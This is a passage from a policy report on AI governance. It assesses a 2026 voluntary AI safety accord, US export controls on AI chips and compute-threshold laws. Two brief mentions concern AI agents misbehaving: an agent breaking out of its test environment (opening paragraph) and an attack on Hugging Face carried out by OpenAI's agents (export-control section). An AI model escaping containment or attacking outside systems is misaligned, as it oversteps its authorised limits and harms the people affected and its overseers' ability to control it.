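The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in at least one respect. The earlier promise to involve outside experts in testing applied to major public releases, while the accord also covers training, when an agent can already break out of its test environment. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law.

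The accord's weak point is the recurring phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what it intends. If it designs a weak monitoring system and the system works as designed, an honest auditor can give it a clean report. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, made a similar criticism when she told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety" (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026).

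Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers entitles the government or the public to see them. Under these layers, no result would oblige a company to delay a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) observes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

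The administration has since taken some steps to implement the accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates the White House announced afterwards. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it would put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies were to have minimum standards for those controls, and each would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

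These dates let outsiders recognise at least some failures, such as a company having no auditor on 1 January. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and those standards are internal, so an auditor may at first have little to judge against except the company's own plans. Outside evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since September, which the accord doesn't require.

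### The case for pledges

Defenders can fairly answer that the alternative to pledges in 2023 was no law at all. Seven companies signed the White House commitments more than a year before California's governor vetoed SB 1047. Companies from different countries can also easily sign the same pledge. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including developers from China, France and South Korea, signed further commitments. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and concentrate on something other than reducing their legal risk. Zuckerberg made a similar case for the 2026 accord, calling it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

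The US administration prefers cooperation to regulation on principle. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach on the day of the signing. On that view, the accord isn't a stopgap, and its lack of penalties is deliberate. The experience of Responsible Care is evidence against relying on this approach where a company's profits conflict with other people's safety.

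A pledge also creates a public standard. Without the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues would have had no agreed list to score companies against. Anthropic has published a page that matches each of its commitments with what it has done, which makes it easier for critics to catch an omission. This benefit depends on precise wording, and the 2023 commitments were often too loosely worded to provide it.

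The strongest legal argument for voluntary pledges is that a public promise can make a company liable for deception. The FTC has used the American ban on deceptive business practices against companies that broke voluntary promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of misleading users about their privacy, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order, so the penalty was not for breaking the original promises.

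It is hard to build a deception case on a phrase like "protecting children", but much easier if a company falsely claims to have hired an independent auditor. A company that openly withdraws a promise, however, is no longer misleading anyone about what it will do. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives companies a reason to describe their practices truthfully, and perhaps vaguely, but doesn't oblige them to keep those practices. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord, which might make the agency more attentive to breaches or more reluctant to embarrass its partners.

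On the first four questions, the 2023 commitments were symbolic, because a breach was often impossible to recognise, nobody was responsible for checking, and the companies could withdraw. The accord does better on the first two because of its auditors and the dates set in December, but it still sets no penalty for a bad finding and lets companies withdraw. It is not known whether either pledge lowered risk. The most useful new evidence would be a case of a company holding back a model because its auditor objected.

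## US export controls on AI chips

Selling a restricted AI chip to China without a licence is a crime in the United States, with penalties that include fines, prison and loss of the right to export. The White House pledges carry no comparable penalties. But the chip controls apply to chip companies and their customers, and American developers of frontier models can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

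The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage". Rules issued in December 2024 aimed more broadly to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Both aims concern a rival country, and whether they also help prevent an AI catastrophe is a separate question.

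### What the controls cover

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The October 2023 rule set its main threshold at 4,800, with a second test for smaller chips that have high performance per unit of area.

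In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking machines. High-bandwidth memory feeds data to the processor beside it, and without fast memory a powerful processor is idle much of the time. The bureau also widened its "foreign direct product" rules, which can apply American law to goods made abroad with American technology. These rules matter because some of the most important chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

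A ban on finished chips limits what Chinese developers can use now, but it becomes much less effective if Chinese factories can later supply the chips themselves. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines are meant to limit that supply.

### Repeated changes of course

The United States introduced the first broad limits on AI chip exports in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and a year later officials tightened the thresholds to cover those chips too, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* recounts. The first rule clearly changed Nvidia's chip designs, but the company kept selling to China.

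In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a much wider rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. On 13 May, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). BIS promised a replacement "in the future", which arrived 18 months later.

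Trump then loosened the older controls as well. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued the formal rule in January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold.

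Sellers had to meet conditions that included enough supply for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports that Trump also tied approval to a 25% fee. None of these conditions concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train.

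By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that a House committee chairman released (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China, so approved licences are a poor measure of what China received. But the approvals do show that the executive branch can quickly relax the controls without asking Congress.

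### Renting chips abroad

Export law traditionally covers shipments of goods, but a Chinese company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia receives none. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting. Demand moved to nearby countries, and according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon appeared among the leading importers of AI chips.

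The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projected that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites these figures from Nikkei Asia. Even if the actual share were half that, it would leave a large gap in a policy meant to deny China computing power.

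BIS released a rule against the practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out its two main parts:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP.
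- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports on what went where.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A few months before the rule, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 1,100 times that many chips to Chinese companies. Both policies work through licences, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they don't seem to reflect a single view of the danger.

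The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" centres that share work. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites without any site needing a licence. That arrangement would suit answering users' questions or running many small experiments better than training a single large model.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service. It had supported a bill that would let it regulate such sales, the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, the agency's position is that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which would mean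 that it did not enforce its rules against a large and visible trade for three years.

Companies reacted to the new rule, some before it existed. Chinese AI companies tried to secure capacity overseas beforehand, according to a Reuters report cited in The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). An adviser to AI companies told CNA that investors had put data centre deals in Malaysia on hold (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*). Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so the effect on Chinese developers is not yet visible.

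### Estimates of smuggling

Estimates of chip smuggling range from millions of dollars to billions, largely because they count different things. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million of restricted Nvidia processors moving through Southeast Asia. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Both figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The $13.4 million covers only shipments investigators could trace, so it is almost certainly too low. The $4.6 billion covers everything Megaspeed bought, and the company denies diverting chips to China.

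Prosecutors can see more because they can seize records. In March 2026 the US Justice Department described an intermediary that had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Roughly $510 million of these allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). No court had yet tested these allegations. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored a bill to reward whistleblowers, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). That implies a total of at least $800 million if the networks' deals don't overlap, but gives no upper limit.

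Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only about 1% of the chips were used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country (HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). The gap therefore reflects where companies send the bill and can't be used to estimate smuggling.

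Enforcement has been uneven. According to a New York Times account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but Commerce, which was in charge, had not (The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*). Commerce blacklisted it on 23 November 2026. By then, US media had reported that intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive who had a close relationship with Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing denies this.

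### Three bills in Congress

The scandal revived three bills that had been moving through Congress for months. Their sponsors wanted to attach them to the annual defence authorisation act, which has passed each year for half a century. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, had agreed. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

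| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other "countries of concern", and restrict remote access to such chips |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination |
| Match Act | Have the US negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment for China, then impose controls on their companies |

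In January, the AI Overwatch Act mainly required licences and gave Congress advance notice of sales, as for major arms exports. The later version contains a ban, although accounts of its length differ. Eastland reports at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, describe it as permanent. An earlier draft of the Match Act banned foreign companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later version would require them to get American permission.

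A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators removed it from the defence package after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Senator Jim Banks, its sponsor, said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. This time the White House helped with the drafting, adding the provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, but it has not endorsed the current bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

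If the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, it will partly fix the weakness that the H200 episode exposed. While the Act's ban lasts, a president could not allow sales of Blackwell-class chips to China just by changing a regulation. As Eastland describes it, the ban does not cover the less advanced H200.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act depends on someone being able to locate a chip after it has left the country. In one method, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply.

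Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is 4,500 km away, roughly the distance to Beijing. The signal and the reply must together travel 9,000 km:

9,000 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 45 ms

A reply from a chip in Beijing takes at least about 45 milliseconds over fibre. Radio and laser links can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which lowers the minimum to 30 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, whatever link it uses.

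A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but can't remove it, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is inconclusive, because indirect cable routes and network equipment may also delay the reply of a chip sitting legally in Malaysia. The server also has to be close to where the chip is supposed to be. With a server in Singapore, a limit of 20 milliseconds would rule out Beijing but not Shenzhen, which is only about 2,600 km away and could answer in about 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum.

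The method fails if someone copies the chip's secret key to a computer near the server and has that computer answer in the chip's place. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The authorities would then have a reason to investigate, but wouldn't know where to look.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House in June, would also allow on-site audits or inventories, periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips, and signal-based checks with a trusted server. Each method has a weakness. For example, prosecutors in the server case allege that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, and an attestation depends on the reliability of the company making it.

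Under that version, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days of the law's enactment, propose rules within 270 days, and have the requirement in force within a year. A bill signed at the end of 2026 would therefore not bind exporters until around the end of 2027. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 required location verification within 180 days. The June text also lets Commerce waive the requirement if it finds, among other things, that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis. The text does not direct Commerce to require a remote off switch or physical changes to chips.

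The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the word of a supporter of the bill.

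Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to the bill on security grounds, comparing it to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that gave the US government a built-in way to read messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in that chip in 1994. The comparison is apt for a mechanism that can alter or disable a chip but weaker for one that only answers a timed query, although any new software on a server can have flaws.

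On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced its own requirement that "neoclouds" outside the United States (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location partly from signal delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors, but that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia also gave no timetable.

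Until November the software was voluntary. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, had judged it unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. One kind of customer no longer has that choice, but Nvidia can drop the requirement whenever it likes. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is renting it, so a chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a company in Beijing would pass every location test.

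### Effects on Chinese AI

The controls have cut Nvidia's direct sales to China. Its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero in August 2026, according to a company statement cited by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. These figures cover only Nvidia's own sales, so they exclude smuggled and rented chips.

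Chinese companies have meanwhile increased their own output. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes the three bills. Shipments are also a rough measure. They don't show how powerful the processors are or what share of the chips on each silicon wafer work (the yield), which one would expect the controls on chipmaking equipment to affect.

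The most relevant result would be the quality of Chinese models. Comparisons often run together several different lags:

- **Chinese and American models.** This is the lag that the export controls are meant to lengthen.
- **Open and closed models.** Anyone can download the weights of an open model. American companies release open models too, and a Chinese company can keep its best model closed, so this lag doesn't measure the distance between the countries.
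- **Cyber skills only.** The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has put the lag here at four to seven months. A model could be that close in hacking and much further behind in biology or AI research.

Even a perfect measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones would not show the effect of the controls, which depends on how far they would have trailed otherwise. Suppose Chinese models trail by six months. If they would have trailed by four months without the controls, because American companies started earlier and had more money, the controls have added two months. If they would have trailed by eight, the controls have shortened the lag by two months.

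Chips that reach China despite the ban complicate the comparison further. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a US House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Singh. If he is right, a small lag would be partly due to these leaks, so it would not show that Chinese developers can do without the chips.

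The rule on remote access may offer a better test in 2027, because it could remove a large amount of computing power on a known date. Suppose rented chips make up a quarter of China's capacity and all of them disappear. Total capacity would return to its earlier level in about three months if it kept tripling every year, or in about five months if it doubled every year. This estimate is rough, since a developer in the middle of a large training run might be delayed longer and one with its own chips might not be delayed at all. Still, it suggests that closing even a large loophole would delay China by months rather than years, unless the controls also slow growth.

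### Buying time or building a competitor

Opponents argue that the controls speed up Chinese progress in chips and AI. A former congressman writing in Townhall voted in 1998 to treat American communications satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He expects the same to happen with chips and sees Huawei's growth as the first sign. Critics add that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power.

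The satellite case is a fair warning about markets where foreign companies can already make a comparable product. It less clearly applies to the most advanced chips, which depend on machines that very few companies can build and that the United States is also trying to control. China already had a policy of replacing foreign chips well before October 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened without the controls. Chinese developers often publish their efficient methods, and American companies can then use them on many more chips.

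The H200 approvals might have shown whether export controls help Huawei, as their opponents claim. If American chips had entered China in large numbers and Huawei's sales had fallen, that would have been good evidence for the claim. But none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, so Huawei's figures for the first half of the year mostly cover a period without that competition.

Supporters say that the controls buy time, and that the gap in computing power will widen as models need more of it. Experts who criticised the H200 decision said the chips would erode the American lead in AI, according to HeadTopics. This seems likely in the short run, because computing power is a constraint and Chinese companies have gone to great expense to get around the ban. Opponents of the controls could still be right over a decade. Many on both sides have a stake in the outcome, most obviously Nvidia,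 which loses sales under the controls.

### Slowing a rival and lowering catastrophic risk

Export controls could slow China's AI development for years without changing the risk of a catastrophe. People who think the controls reduce that risk usually argue that a large lead gives a country time to be careful. For example, an American developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model could hold the model back for six months without a Chinese developer overtaking it.

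A leading American developer's closest rivals are mostly American. If Anthropic paused for six months, it would probably lose customers to OpenAI and Google long before it had to worry about China. A national lead creates room for caution only if something makes all the leading American companies use that room, and the export controls don't require them to. The controls also did nothing to prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI's agents carried out.

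A stronger argument is that fewer developers will reach the frontier. Each additional developer is one more organisation that could lose control of a system, have its weights stolen or release a dangerous model. Delaying Chinese developers also helps defenders when those developers publish their weights, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. If American models reach a given level of hacking ability several months earlier, software companies can use them to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability. American developers would have to let defenders use their models in time, but they wouldn't have to slow down.

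But the controls may harm cooperation. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures" in response. If each government suspects the other of trying to win an AI race, they will find it harder to agree on limits or share information about accidents. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for verified safety measures, but so far it hasn't. Trump instead attached a fee when he allowed the H200 sales.

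The controls could also make later cooperation easier or harder to verify. Verifying limits on training runs would require reliable records of who has large numbers of chips, and the new monthly reports and location checks begin to provide them. But these records cover only American chips, so the more Chinese developers use Huawei's, the less of their computing power the records would include.

The old diffusion rule's control on model weights was more directly connected to catastrophic risk because it addressed the spread of the dangerous systems themselves. BIS removed it in November 2026 along with the rest of the rule.

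The chip controls place real constraints on chip sellers, because the thresholds are specific, breaches carry criminal penalties, and no company can exempt itself. Their weak point is independent checking, as the handling of Megaspeed showed. The H200 decision also showed that heavy lobbying can persuade the government to loosen the rules. There is good evidence that the controls changed behaviour, because Nvidia redesigned its chips and Chinese companies turned to renting and smuggling chips. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. The case that they reduce catastrophic risk is much weaker, because they do not limit how fast the companies closest to the frontier can move.

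## Training-compute thresholds in law and proposed limits on training

Export controls determine who can buy AI chips. Several laws instead set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP).

These laws use the total amount of training computation to decide which developers have extra safety duties, but they don't limit that amount. A developer can train a model with a hundred times as much computation as the threshold, as long as it does the required reporting and risk assessment.

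### The lines in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then meet the obligations for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* also allows the European Commission to put a model below that threshold in the same category if it is just as capable. The Commission must change the threshold when technical progress requires it, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

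California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states impose their fullest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

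President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report them. A cluster of that capacity would need about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and at full speed it would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

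### Calculating a model's training compute

For the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, a developer can estimate the total in advance:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N counts only the parameters used.

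Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the EU threshold. Trained on 17 trillion tokens, the same model would be just over it, at 1.02 × 10²⁵. Further training could also push the model over the threshold, because the EU counts compute from the whole process up to release. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory part of the Act, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do.

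The formula works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task. Every attempt uses computation, though the developer may train on only some of them. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were, and leading developers often keep even N and D secret. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

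### How well compute tracks danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the best-known defence of these thresholds, argues that training compute is the most suitable metric for an initial filter. Compute correlates with capability, a developer can calculate it before a model exists, and outsiders can in principle verify it. A high threshold also excludes universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler don't think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

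The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. Newer, smaller models often outperform older ones that took far more compute to train.

Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they disagree mostly about which errors are acceptable. A threshold that covers a harmless model gives a rich company some unnecessary paperwork, while one that misses a dangerous model may leave the developer with no duty to examine it. The case against thresholds is therefore strongest where models trained with less compute than the threshold can still be dangerous.

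Better training methods make that more likely every year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln g

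If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. At a sixfold yearly improvement, the same reduction will take about 1.3 years. If AI systems doubled the speed of research into training methods, the threefold improvement would become ninefold, and the reduction would take just over a year. The threefold estimate comes from tests of how well models predict text, so skills such as hacking could improve at a different rate. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

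According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more models that are unremarkable for their time. It can also miss small models that would have caused widespread alarm when the law passed.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A threshold that covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would be easier for a regulator to handle. However, it could leave out a model that can help someone make a pathogen, and that model doesn't become safer because newer models are larger.

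### Capability that the count misses

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), by Pistillo and Villalobos, examines how developers could get frontier capabilities without crossing a training-compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the four techniques they identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute when the model runs.

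A related problem is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a small one that can match much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. An earlier version of New York's law covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, but the amended definition has no such clause. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer under the law, so the gap matters more when a different company does the distilling.

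Reinforcement learning counts towards the total in California and New York, but it can change how much capability a developer gets from each operation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. For GPT-5, OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. This is good evidence that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. It is weaker evidence against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because both models were probably above it.

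Training-compute thresholds exclude computation at run time, so a developer can run a model on one problem for hours, or run thousands of copies at once, without adding to its training total. *Beyond Training* compared the existing regimes and found that none imposed a duty based on run-time computation. Such a duty would be hard to design because the same model might spend a second on one user's question and a week on another's.

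California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of which models are covered, taking into account whether outsiders could verify that a model meets it, but only the legislature can change the law. The European Commission can act faster because it can designate an individual model regardless of its training compute, but it would first have to find out that the model was dangerous.

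### Proposals for a real limit

Some researchers want governments to ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a ceiling. The lowest is 10²⁴ FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The highest is 10²⁷ FLOP, in two proposals, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

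MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the training compute of some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but training new ones on that scale would be banned. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the ban could last for decades.

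Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The limit is low because people could combine small groups of chips for a larger training run. At half their theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such groups working together could reach 10²⁴ in about two weeks, if slow connections didn't delay them.

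*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a developer could evade compute limits by spreading one training run over many small sites. It suggests countermeasures including chip tracking, forensic accounting, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its processing power.

Aguirre's plan relies more on hardware. Chips would report their total computation to an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the ceiling as training methods improved, since those improvements would weaken a fixed threshold.

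### Checking what chips are doing

To enforce a ceiling on training compute, inspectors would need to check what chips are computing. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not show this.

One way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat part of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training on trusted hardware and compares the results. A match supports the developer's account of that run, but the developer could have run something else on other chips. The inspector therefore also has to establish how every chip in the facility was used throughout, for example by measuring electricity use and network traffic.

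Other methods restrict what the chips can do. With offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it periodically receives a new licence. Limits on the connections between groups of chips would slow large training runs, which constantly exchange data, but would interfere less with answering users' questions. Reinforcement learning complicates that distinction because it is a form of training in which much of the work is generating answers.

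Most of these tools are not ready. Scher and colleagues say remote checks are at an early stage and expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors, cameras, measurements and repeated workloads would together be technically sufficient, partly because inspectors could shut down a facility if doubts remained. A shutdown would prevent a violation at a known site but would also stop any legitimate work there.

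### Finding hidden chips

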